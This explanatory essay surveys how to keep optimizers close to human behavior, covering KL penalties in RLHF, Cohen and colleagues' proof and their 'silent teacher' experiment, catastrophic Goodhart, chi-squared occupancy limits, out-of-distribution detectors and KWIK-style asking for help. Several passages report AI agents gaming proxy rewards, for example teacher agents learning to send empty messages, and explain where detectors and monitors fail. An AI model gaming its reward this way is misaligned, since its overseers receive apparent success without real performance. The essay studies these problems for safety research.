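A nat, the unit used with natural logarithms, is about 1.44 bits. Taylor's measure uses the largest ratio between the two distributions, whereas KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio over the outputs of P. Suppose a system produces some outcome 1% of the time, people produce it one time in a million, and all other outcomes have the same relative probabilities in both distributions. The largest ratio is 10,000, or 13.3 bits of unnaturalness, but the KL divergence is only 0.08 nats, or 0.12 bits. A commenter on Taylor's post suspected that the maximum would be harder to hack than KL divergence for this reason.

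A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and for a language model the actions are the words it writes. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a policy π to maximize

E_π[r(x)] − β D_KL(π‖π₀),

where r is the reward model's score, π₀ is the model before this stage of training, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain what happens without the penalty. The best policy then puts all its probability on the single text with the highest reward, and in practice the model's writing becomes repetitive and less fluent. This would be undesirable even if the reward were perfect.

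With the penalty, the best policy is

π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with π₀ as the prior and the reward as evidence. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, the best policy makes no text more than e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as before. A bounded reward therefore gives the best policy a cap of Taylor's kind, of about 14 bits. An unbounded reward gives none.

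### Close to the model but far from people

The base policy π₀ is usually a model trained to predict human writing, not human behavior. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a policy that stays close to such a model can still behave unlike people.

Their simplest example is a coin toss in which heads stands for an action that a trusted person never takes. A model of that person gives heads a probability of 0.5%. The divergence of the person from the model is 0.005 nats, so the model is good by the usual standard. A policy that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the person, because it sometimes does what the person never does. An optimizer could choose heads every time with a divergence of only 5.3 nats from the model. Training a model to imitate people makes the divergence of people from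 the model small, but the divergence of the model from people can still be large.

The paper's main theorem shows that the problem persists even with an ideal predictor and any amount of data. The predictor, known as Solomonoff induction, considers every computable model of its data and gives a model with an n-bit program an initial weight of 2⁻ⁿ. Write K for the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something. Let U be the proxy utility, E an event that has never happened before, ξ the predictor, h the history so far, and v any target below the highest achievable utility. When E happens, some policy achieves more than v although its total divergence from the predictor stays below about

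C + K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ(h)) bits,

where C is a small constant. The last term is the length of a number that the proof needs as an input. The proof works as follows:

1. Take any model of how people behave. Build a variant that makes the same predictions until E happens and then switches to a policy that scores above v on U.
2. The variant's program is longer by only the number of bits in the formula, which can be called Δ. Its initial weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.
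3. Because E has never happened, the two have made identical predictions, and no amount of past data can favor the original.
4. When E happens, the predictor therefore gives at least 2^(−Δ) of its weight to the high-scoring policy. Following that policy costs at most Δ bits in total, however long it continues.

If Δ were 30, a lifetime budget of 30 bits would let the optimizer switch permanently to pursuing the proxy near-maximally, even if no person would ever act that way. More training data helps only by including simple events that could otherwise have served as E. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions after training on enormous datasets.

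The theorem shows that such a policy exists within the limit, but not that training would find it. No real system can run Solomonoff induction, but Cohen and colleagues regard it as an idealization of careful, open-minded prediction, so they expect the problem to become more relevant as predictors improve. They don't blame KL divergence, which at least keeps the probability of an action at zero if the base policy would never take it. Limiting total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability of any event, would be worse. Under that limit, even if the base policy were a perfect copy of the trusted policy, only actions that maximize the proxy would gain probability. They propose replacing the base policy with an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure.

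### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues also looked for this behavior in a real language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation with a student. Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model that was then close to the state of the art, wrote the student's lines and served as the base policy for the teacher. A separate model scored the positivity of each student reply from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens (words or parts of words).

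In early attempts with an ordinary penalty, the agent either ignored the penalty after finding a high-reward strategy or never learned anything. The experimenters therefore built the policy so that its total KL divergence could not exceed a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats. They trained three agents with the 20-nat budget and four with the 10-nat budget, and discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it had learned too little.

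The agents learned to exchange empty messages. An empty message from the teacher tended to produce an empty reply, which counted as neutral and earned 0.5. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher used much of it early on to start this pattern, and continuing the pattern took almost none. It also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more replies. With 10 nats, the teacher used nearly its whole budget on the same change and succeeded only part of the time.

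With a budget of 10 nats, a policy can always do something that the base model does about once in 22,000 times. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps silent in this way in even one in 22,000 real conversations. The agent's behavior therefore probably differed more from people's than from the base model's, as in the coin example.

GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred the teacher with less optimization.

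| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex and unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10 nats | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Base model against 20 nats | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10 nats against 20 nats | 82.3% | 85.7% |

Making the conversations longer without raising the budget lowered the average divergence per token, but it didn't make silence rarer, and with a budget of 20 nats silence became more frequent. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total divergence, which matches the earlier point about per-step limits.

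The experiment supports part of the theory by showing that an optimizer turned a predictive model toward silence, a simple behavior that people rarely show. It doesn't confirm that high-reward behavior is simple because it is optimal, since silence would be simple under any reward. The result was also harmless, and it comes from a handful of runs with one model.

### Rare, enormous errors

A KL limit can fail even when the base policy is exactly right. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) model the proxy reward as true utility plus an error and ask how often the error is very large. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t, as in a power law. If errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any average proxy reward with as little KL divergence as desired, while its true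 utility stays at about the base level.

A policy can add at least about 10 to its average reward by raising the total probability of errors above a high threshold t to 10/t. If errors above t originally have a probability of 1/t³, then for t = 1,000 the new policy makes such errors 1% of the time instead of once in a billion, and its KL divergence from the original policy is 0.15 nats. For t = 1,000,000, the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. If the original probability were e⁻ᵗ, the divergence would be about 10 nats in both cases.

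Kwa and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result. If V and X are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then gradually relaxing the KL penalty makes true utility grow without limit. This can fail without independence, even if the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every value of V. In a counterexample, V follows a normal distribution, and the proxy has errors only when V lies between −1 and 1. Selecting for ever higher proxy scores then drives V toward zero, because only mediocre outputs have errors large enough to reach the highest scores.

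To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, although one set was ambiguous. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores. Producing the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would require about 13 nats and raise the average reward by only 0.03, so this failure did not seem possible, though they couldn't search every text. Because earlier experiments had found that true quality eventually falls as optimization continues, they suspect that the errors of real reward models depend on quality.

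A bounded reward would rule out the heavy-tailed failure, but it could introduce another error. If a stock-trading system's reward has a lower limit, a large loss and a ruinous one can receive the same reward, which leaves the system no incentive to prefer the smaller loss.

### Other measures of distance

If KL divergence misses rare, extreme departures because it averages logarithms, a measure that gives more weight to large ratios might do better. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose the chi-squared divergence,

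χ²(P‖Q) = E_P[P(x)/Q(x) − 1],

which averages the ratio itself. The table compares the measures on the power-law example.

| Threshold t | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence | Bits of unnaturalness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.15 nats | 100,000 | 23 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003 nats | 100,000,000 | 43 |

As the errors become rarer and larger, KL divergence shrinks while the other two measures grow.

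Laidlaw and colleagues also change the limit so that it compares occupancy measures, which record how often a policy reaches each combination of state and action, instead of action probabilities, the usual choice in language model training. Small changes in action can lead to very different situations. In their simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step has action probabilities close to those of the base policy but still takes the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

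Their theorem assumes that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r over the states and actions of the base policy. With both rewards measured in standard deviations,

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)).

If r = 0.8 and the proxy gain and χ² are both 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5. If χ² is 4 instead, the lower bound is −0.25, so the true reward might fall. The theorem guarantees an improvement only when the lower bound is positive, which the operator can check without knowing the true reward, given an estimate of r.

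The experiments covered five tasks. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, and higher is better. The units differ between tasks.

| Task | Base policy | No limit | KL on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
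| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Without a limit, every policy did worse than the base policy. The usual KL penalty prevented most of the damage, but it allowed almost no improvement in the pandemic and insulin tasks. For insulin, most of the gain came from comparing occupancy instead of actions, since a KL penalty on occupancy reached −48.9. The language model had no separate occupancy measure, because the two comparisons are equivalent for a single reply. Its "true" reward was a larger reward model.

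These results are somewhat optimistic, because the table uses the penalty weight that gave the highest true reward for each method. An operator who could measure the true reward wouldn't need a proxy. However, Laidlaw and colleagues report that chi-squared and occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of weights, which makes a good weight easier to guess.

Occupancy is also hard to compute directly, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the policy's states and actions from those of the base policy, then convert its output into the penalty. That network is a detector that the policy trains against, so its mistakes can matter in the same way as any other detector's. The guarantee is also relative to the base policy, so if that policy is a learned model of people, the coin example still applies whichever divergence the designers choose.

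## The case for asking whether the examples settle the question

In the coin example, an optimizer could exploit the small probability the model assigned to heads. The trusted person could have ruled out heads at once if the system had asked. The system should therefore ask whenever its examples do not settle the question. Taylor and colleagues call the problem of recognizing those cases inductive ambiguity identification.

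On this view, detectors test the wrong property by checking how unfamiliar an item looks. A screwdriver with a purple handle may look unlike every example and still be plainly fine, while the examples may not settle whether a familiar-looking item is fine. Taylor and colleagues illustrate the second case with a story they call a classic parable, which Dreyfus and Dreyfus recounted in 1992. The US Army trains a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, and it does suspiciously well. Researchers then notice that all the Soviet tanks appear in sunshine and all the American ones under clouds, so the network has learned to measure brightness. The story isn't a documented experiment, but the computer scientist Tom Dietterich told Taylor and colleagues of a similar mishap in the laboratory. A classifier for bugs on microscope slides had learned to use the size of the air bubbles, which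 differed because the slides for each type of bug were made on a different day.

Suppose the network now receives a photograph of an American tank in sunshine. A detector that checks each feature separately would flag nothing, because American tanks and sunshine both appear in the training photographs. But classifying by tank type and classifying by brightness both fit every training photograph, and they give this one opposite labels.

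### What detectors measure instead

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make the related complaint that most detectors measure a classifier's confidence or an item's distance from the training features, which is not the same as detecting whether the item comes from a different distribution.

In one experiment, a network learned to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy and was then shown dogs. The network had never needed to learn what separates dogs from cats, so the two had overlapping features. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the normal images with an AUROC of only 0.54.

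To see how much a better formula could help, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both normal images and outliers, an advantage no ordinary detector has. On outliers close to the ImageNet classes, its AUROC was still more than 0.05 below a perfect 1.0, even with features from ViT-G/14, a very large vision model. They call this error irreducible, though a nonlinear classifier might remove some of it. Another part of the error came from irrelevant features. Keeping only the most useful directions in the feature space raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by over 0.10 on average. But finding those directions required access to the outliers, and the best directions for one set of outliers made detection worse on others.

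Confidence-based detectors had different problems. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so low confidence on them is reasonable, and the detectors separated them from outliers with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The classifiers were also as confident about pictures of striped textures as about normal images. Across 14 networks, the average FPR95 was over 60%. In a text test, a language model that was 96% accurate on its original task accepted more than 90% of the items from two other datasets.

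Some of the usual remedies did little better. Outlier exposure lowered a classifier's accuracy by over 10% on images that had changed in style or quality but not in subject. Li and colleagues also tried a "none of these" class, training a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the sample outliers. The network then classified bottles and cans as outliers, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups.

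Modeling the normal data more accurately doesn't necessarily improve outlier detection. Suppose normal items follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0, outliers follow one with mean 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the normal items scores strangeness by distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. A model centered far to the left fits the normal items badly, but it scores items as stranger the further right they are, which gives an AUROC of 0.92. Nobody could know to move the center left without knowing where the outliers are.

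*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) partly answers this complaint by attributing some apparent failures to faulty tests. One detector had an AUROC of 0.33 on scanned documents in which memos served as the outliers. Its training data had included memos, so it was right to treat them as familiar. When Balachandran retrained the model without memos, AUROC rose to 0.91. But the corrected tests also support part of the complaint. In 19 settings, a classifier trained with labeled outliers identified them with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without those labels did as well.

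Li and colleagues still aim to detect items from a different distribution, whereas *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) argues for detecting the items that a particular model gets wrong. If f(x) is the model's answer and Ω(x) is the right one, the model's scope is the set of items for which f(x) = Ω(x), and an ideal monitor flags everything else. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with aircraft that land by camera, makes the same distinction. A model can be right about unfamiliar inputs and wrong about familiar ones, so out-of-distribution detection is at best a rough proxy for detecting errors.

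This target suits an optimizer, since people mainly want to know where the proxy is wrong. Nobody can build the ideal monitor without already knowing Ω, but a system can check whether the rules it treats as plausible agree.

### Agree or ask

Arbital's number example shows how such a check works. The category includes 3, 5, 13 and 19 but not 4, 14 or 28. Suppose the system considers three rules that all fit these numbers.

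| New number | All odd numbers | Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | Primes from 3 to 19 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| 8 | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| 9 | accept | accept | reject | ask |
| 21 | accept | reject | reject | ask |

If the system asks about 9 and the answer is no, only the prime rule is left, and the system doesn't need to ask about 21. If the answer is yes, the prime rule is ruled out, but the other two rules still give different answers for 21, so the system asks once more. Two questions are always enough to settle every number.

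Measuring distance from the examples would give different results. Both 7 and 15 are two away from the nearest accepted example, but the rules agree on 7 and disagree on 15. The number 1,000,000 is far from all the examples, yet all three rules reject it, so nobody has to look at it.

The test is also closely related to a conservative concept. A system that rejected every disputed number instead of asking would accept only the primes from 3 to 19, which is the narrowest of the three rules. If it asks, it may learn that 9 is acceptable.

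### KWIK learning

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) formalized this idea as KWIK learning. The learner starts with a set of hypotheses H that contains the true rule h*. In each round it receives an item x and either predicts h*(x) to within ε or answers "I don't know". After an "I don't know", it observes the right answer, possibly with noise. A run fails if any prediction is wrong, and the probability of failure must be at most δ. The number of "I don't know" answers must also stay within a fixed limit. An adversary may choose the items, so the guarantee doesn't require new items to resemble old ones.

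If the set of hypotheses H is finite and the answers have no noise, the agree-or-ask test meets these conditions with at most |H| − 1 questions. The system asks only when two remaining hypotheses disagree, so each answer eliminates at least one of them. The true rule is never eliminated, so after |H| − 1 eliminations it is the only one left.

The agree-or-ask test can greatly reduce the number of questions a learner asks. In one of the paper's examples, a bar has n regular customers. One of them starts a fight whenever present, unless another customer, the peacemaker, is there too. With 20 customers there are over a million possible groups, but only 20 × 19 = 380 ways to assign the two roles. A learner that memorized the result for each group might need a million answers, while the agree-or-ask test needs at most 379.

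KWIK learning also works for some infinite sets of hypotheses. Suppose each road on a map has three features, and its cost is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. A road with features (1, 1, 1) costs 3, and one with features (1, 0, 0) costs 1. Subtracting the second road from the first shows that a road with features (0, 1, 1) must cost 2. The cost of a road with features (0, 0, 1) could still be anything. The system has seen neither of these last two roads, but it only has to ask about the one with features (0, 0, 1). With three features, it never has to ask more than three times.

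Noise greatly increases the number of questions a learner needs. One question would be enough if a person could state a coin's probability of heads, but if the learner can only watch tosses, the paper's method needs up to 738 of them to estimate the probability to within 0.05 with 95% confidence.

A richer set of hypotheses can also make the system ask too often. Suppose the number example includes a fourth rule, "only 3, 5, 13 and 19". This rule rejects every new number, so the system can no longer accept 7 or any other new number without asking. If the set contained every possible rule, the system would have to ask about every new item, because each rule that accepts the item would have a counterpart that differs only in rejecting it.

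Even fairly simple rules can take many questions to learn. Suppose an item is acceptable only if it has every required feature, and the learner doesn't know which of n features are required. If a bad item lacks several features, its rejection doesn't show which one mattered. A KWIK learner, which must never be wrong, may need a number of questions that grows like 2^(n/2), or about a million for n = 40. A learner that rejects whenever it is unsure, and hears about its mistakes, makes at most n + 1 of them, or 41, all by turning away good items. So for rules of this kind, a guarantee of never being wrong can take far more questions than a cautious boundary takes corrections.

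Taylor and colleagues wrote in 2016 that efficient KWIK methods existed only for simple cases, such as small finite sets and linear rules with few features. They also considered conformal prediction, which outputs a set of plausible labels that contains the right one, say, 95% of the time. An ambiguous item usually gets several labels, so the method reveals ambiguity. But it assumes that new items come from roughly the same source as old ones, and a 5% error rate is too high where a single mistake could be very harmful.

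Asking also requires someone who can answer. Anyone who knows the category can say whether it includes 9, but a person may not know whether an unfamiliar compound in a burrito is poisonous. Commenting on the burrito problem, Christiano links conservative concepts to identifying ambiguous inductions, and thinks such techniques could help an AI avoid mistakes. But that assumes a good judge is available, because without one the system can identify the right question and still get a wrong answer.

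### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, apply the idea to a system that copies a person's actions. The imitator assigns probabilities to many models of the person and updates them whenever the person acts. At each step it does the following:

1. Rank the models from most to least probable. Keep each model whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that model and all those ranked above it.
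2. For each action, find the lowest probability that any of these models gives it, and take the action with that probability.
3. Use whatever probability is left over to ask the person to choose.

For example, one model might give three actions probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and another might give them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The imitator takes each action with the lower of its two probabilities, which are 0.5, 0.3 and 0, and asks the remaining 20% of the time. It never takes the third action on its own, because one plausible model gives the person no chance of taking it.

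The paper tests the method on a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. Each recommendation consists of four yes-or-no choices, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. A client quits if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million models of the agent. Over 32,768 steps, of which about 12,300 called for a recommendation, it asked for help 487 times on average. No client quit in any of the 20 runs.

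The theorems show that the imitator asks less and less often, and that an event stays unlikely if it would have been extremely unlikely with the person in charge. But the bounds are very loose. Theorem 1 limits the sum, over all steps, of the cubed probability of asking. If the travel agent's half a million models start out equally likely, the limit is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, although the sum can't exceed the number of steps in the run, which is 32,768.

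This imitator could fix the coin example. If at least one plausible model of the person gives heads a probability of zero, the imitator never chooses heads unaided, so an optimizer that has to stay close to the imitator can't choose it either. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose the imitator as the base policy for training with a KL limit, under the principle "Don't do anything I mightn't do". They explain that it isn't practical yet because its general form is intractable, and without a good approximation nobody can test the proposal on a real system. The true model also has to be in the set, and the designers have to choose α well below its initial probability, which they usually don't know.

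### When the right hypothesis is missing

The main objection to this approach is that unanimity among the hypotheses shows that the examples settle the question only if the correct hypothesis is among them. In the number example, the true category might be the odd numbers from 3 to 19 that contain no digit 7. That rule fits all the examples, but it isn't one of the three that the system considers. All three accept 7, so the system wrongly accepts it without asking.

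Li, Littman and Walsh left open the case where the true rule is missing. A later version of KWIK learning allows for this case, but Taylor and colleagues point out that the number of questions may then grow exponentially with the number of features, even for linear rules. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) also allows for it, but guarantees only a limit on regret, the extra loss compared with the best available strategy, rather than no mistakes.

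Bayesian classifiers, which keep a probability distribution over their own parameters, have the same weakness. One with a variable for how much light levels matter could report uncertainty about an American tank in sunshine. Taylor and colleagues say this depends on having the right variables, which is hard in practice.

In their 2025 paper on detectors, Li and colleagues trained a Bayesian final layer on fixed features to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks, and measured how well its uncertainty identified outliers. As the training data grew, the plausible models converged and detection got worse. With unlimited data, the models would agree on a label for every input, including those that belong to none of the three classes.

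This result seems to depend on how varied the models are. All the models in the experiment were linear functions of the same features, so enough normal data determined their answers on every input. But in the tank parable, more photographs of Soviet tanks in sunshine would never rule out the brightness rule. Disagreement lasts if the set contains rules that agree on the data and differ elsewhere. However, a set with many such rules also produces many questions, so designers can't avoid the problem just by adding hypotheses.

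### Generating the hypotheses

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has worked on having the system generate the hypotheses itself. In the podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, on AXRP, he describes what he calls model splintering, when the features behind a goal stop occurring together. Concept extrapolation means extending the goal to situations where this happens. Sometimes there are several sensible extensions, and sometimes there is only one, as with a car painted a new color, which is obviously still a car.

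Armstrong's toy example uses pictures of smiling faces with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling faces with the word "sad". An AI earns a reward for happy pictures, then learns to change the text. Until then it had no reason to distinguish the expression from the word. When it sees an unsmiling face labeled "happy", it should produce both interpretations of the reward, so that it or a person can choose between them. Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, has published a benchmark for this step.

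Even simple images contain far too many features to consider every candidate. In another test, each image shows two handwritten digits, one above the other, and in training both are zeros or both are ones. A person sees two possible rules, one for each digit, but every curve of every digit could also separate the two classes. Armstrong uses unlabeled images to narrow the candidates. If many of them show a zero above a one, or the reverse, the top and bottom digits are the features that no longer vary together, and the system needs to consider only those two rules.

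This might suit an optimizer fairly well, because its outputs are themselves unlabeled data. If they have the usual shape of a screwdriver but a different alloy, they show that shape and material can vary separately. The system could then ask which one matters, but only if it records the alloy.

Armstrong also believes that a system with a good model of the world would find the intended hypothesis fairly easily. An AI trained on videos of happy people might conclude that its goal is to make such videos, since that fits the data best, but "make actual people happy" should still rank far above hypotheses about stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. Armstrong calls this a strong belief and has not proved it. Armstrong also says it is easy to construct toy cases in which extrapolation fails because there are too many options and a bad choice would do too much harm.

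## Whether distance from human examples can be measured

Like Armstrong's method, every check on an optimizer's output depends on how the system describes items. Flagging depends on it most, because a detector has to measure how far an item is from the examples. If that distance is a fact about the item, designers can hope to measure it better with more data and larger models. But if it partly reflects the description, more data won't determine it, and designers have to choose a description before they know which differences will matter.

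### Strange images with high likelihoods

One natural measure of an item's strangeness is how rarely items like it occur. A generative model learns the distribution of its training examples, and many such models can compute the probability density p(x) of any item x, known as its likelihood. Items unlike the examples should have low likelihoods, so Nguyen and colleagues thought a model of p(x) might catch their evolved images.

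Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this expectation in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained Glow, a network that computes exact likelihoods, on one image collection and then gave it images from another. The table shows the results in bits per dimension, which is roughly the number of bits the model would need to encode each pixel value. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood.

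| Training images | New images of the same kind | Images of another kind |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.96 | 1.83 (handwritten digits) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the gap in the first row makes a typical house number about 2³³⁰⁰ times as likely as a typical CIFAR-10 image. Models trained on celebrity faces or on ImageNet also gave house numbers higher likelihoods than the kind of images they were trained on, and so did two other types of generative model trained on CIFAR-10. Averaging five models made almost no difference. A model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images higher likelihoods than house numbers. Images of a single color had the highest likelihood, at 0.59 bits.

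Nalisnick and colleagues explain that the house numbers "sit inside" CIFAR-10, meaning that their pixel values have about the same average but vary less. Suppose a model correctly treats its training data as normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average log-likelihood of such data is −1.42. Other data with the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5 stay closer to the peak, so their average log-likelihood under the model is higher, at −1.04. Over 3,072 independent values, this difference adds up to a likelihood ratio of about e¹¹⁵⁰. Reducing the contrast of an image raised its likelihood, as expected under this explanation. The derivation is approximate and covers only a simplified version of Glow.

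Researchers have since offered other explanations. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, blame the common assumption that the data come from a single bell-shaped distribution. Replacing it with a mixture of several distributions lowered the likelihood of the outliers in both pairs in the table. Another explanation is that the models assign higher likelihood to images simpler than those they trained on, but *Resultant* (2024) points out that this can't explain failures where both collections are about equally complex.

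Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, ask why these models never generate the outliers to which they assign high likelihoods. Density is probability per unit of volume, so a tiny region can have a high density and almost no probability. For example, a region that fills one billionth of the space and produces one sample in a million has 1,000 times the average density. Simple images can lie in such regions because they vary in fewer ways. Their detector therefore accepts an image only if its likelihood is high and the model also allows enough kinds of variation around it. It matched or beat other detectors that use the same generative models.

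An optimizer's output may well be simpler than what people make. The empty messages that the teacher learned to send are one example, and a design with fewer parts might be another. A detector that checks only for low likelihood could rate such outputs as especially normal.

### Why the most likely item can be untypical

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and someone tosses it 1,000 times. The most likely single sequence is all heads, which is about 10⁷⁰ times as likely as any particular sequence with 600 heads. But nobody will ever see it, because there are so many sequences with roughly 600 heads that together they have nearly all the probability. Similarly, a standard normal distribution in D dimensions has its highest density at the center, but when D is large, almost all samples lie about √D from the center.

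In a discussion under *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, one commenter applied this to the burrito problem, suggesting burritos that have low information content, meaning high probability, given some good recipes. A respondent objected that such burritos would be small, cold and crystalline, because the atoms in a warm burrito can be arranged in so many ways that each arrangement has a minute probability, whereas a cold crystal allows few arrangements. A search for the most probable burrito would therefore return something no cook has ever made. The respondent favored comparing whole distributions instead, for example by writing the learned distribution as a program and allowing only simple changes to it.

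A typicality test tries to fix the problem by rejecting items that are too likely as well as items that are too unlikely. It accepts x if

|−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε,

where H is the average of −log p(x) over normal items and ε sets the tolerance. For the coin, H is 971 bits and the all-heads sequence has 737, so the test rejects it. But 600 heads followed by 400 tails has 971 bits and passes. Most people would find that sequence very strange, because they notice the order as well as the number of heads. Li and colleagues add that there are several definitions of typicality, that they can give very different results, and that the choice among them can be arbitrary.

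### How density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that even a perfect density model would not be enough to detect anomalies reliably. They start from the principle that, with unlimited data, describing the same items differently without losing information should not change a detector's results. A perfect classifier meets this condition, but a detector that uses density doesn't.

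Let x be the diameter of a screwdriver's shaft as a fraction of the largest diameter, and suppose that x has density 2x on [0, 1], so thin shafts are rare. A detector that rejects the 1% of shafts with the lowest density would reject those with x below 0.1, since 0.1² = 0.01.

Now describe each shaft by its cross-sectional area, which is proportional to x². The chance that x² is at most t is the chance that x is at most √t, which is t. The area is therefore uniformly distributed, and the rare region near zero has disappeared. In general, if f is the change of description,

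p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |f′(x)|.

Here f′(x) = 2x, so the new density is 2x/(2x) = 1. An engineer might instead record bending stiffness, which is proportional to x⁴. The density is then 2x/(4x³) = 1/(2x²), which is highest for the thinnest shafts.

| Shaft diameter, x | Density by diameter | Density by area | Density by stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

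The three measurements contain the same information. Yet the thinnest shaft has the lowest probability density when shafts are measured by diameter and the highest when they are measured by stiffness. Mahalanobis distance adjusts for a change of units, but not for a nonlinear change such as the one from diameter to stiffness.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that, for nearly any ranking of the items, some change of description makes the densities follow that ranking, and it needs to alter only one feature. Converting the features to a standard shape, such as a normal distribution, doesn't help, because with two or more features a further change can swap the densities of any two items while leaving the overall distribution exactly as it was. The typicality test has the same weakness, because it accepts everything when the distribution is uniform.

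Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that engineers rarely choose features to mislead a detector. But cameras and file formats involve many choices that nobody made with anomaly detection in mind. One of Le Lan and Dinh's examples is a picture that is almost entirely black, with a few white pixels. The white pixels stand out to the eye, but both density tests flag only a certain dark gray.

The proof applies to continuous measurements. It doesn't carry over directly to text, which has probabilities instead of densities, but someone still has to decide which texts count as the same item. For example, if a plan has a thousand equally common wordings, each wording is a thousand times rarer than the plan.

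The ratio of two densities, p(x)/q(x), doesn't depend on the coordinates used to describe the data, because a change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor. Le Lan and Dinh consider such ratios more promising than a single density, but designers then have to specify q, the distribution of the anomalies, which is usually a guess. The operator of an optimizer can instead use the distribution of the optimizer's own outputs as q. Taylor's rule for when to trust a classifier, bits of unnaturalness and KL divergence all use ratios of this kind. In principle, a limit based on such a ratio on how far a search departs from human behavior doesn't depend on the coordinates, although estimates of the two distributions still do.

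### What a learner can find out from normal examples

The support doesn't depend on the coordinates either. If human-made items never occur in some region, that remains true under any other description that keeps all the information. So an item can be off-support whatever the coordinates, even when its distance from the examples depends on them. Le Lan and Dinh doubt that real data have such clean edges, since even slight random noise gives every possible image some chance of occurring. The remaining difficulty is learning the support from a finite number of examples.

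Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that no learner trained only on normal items is guaranteed to approach the best possible performance against every kind of outlier. For ordinary neural networks, this is true even if the outliers never overlap with the normal items. A guarantee requires further assumptions, such as a definite gap between the two.

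Formally, a domain D consists of a distribution of normal items, a distribution of outliers, and the share of outliers in use. R_D(h) is the expected loss of a rule h on that mixture. Detection is learnable for a set of rules H and a set of domains if there is an algorithm A and a sequence ε(n) that shrinks to zero such that, for every domain in the set,

E_S[R_D(A(S)) − inf_{h∈H} R_D(h)] ≤ ε(n),

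where S is a sample of n normal items. The learner can't discover the share of outliers, α, from normal items alone, so it needs one rule that is nearly the best for every α. This leads to a necessary condition:

inf_h R^α(h) = (1 − α) inf_h R^in(h) + α inf_h R^out(h) for every α from 0 up to 1,

where R^in is the loss on normal items, R^out is the loss on outliers, and R^α is their weighted average.

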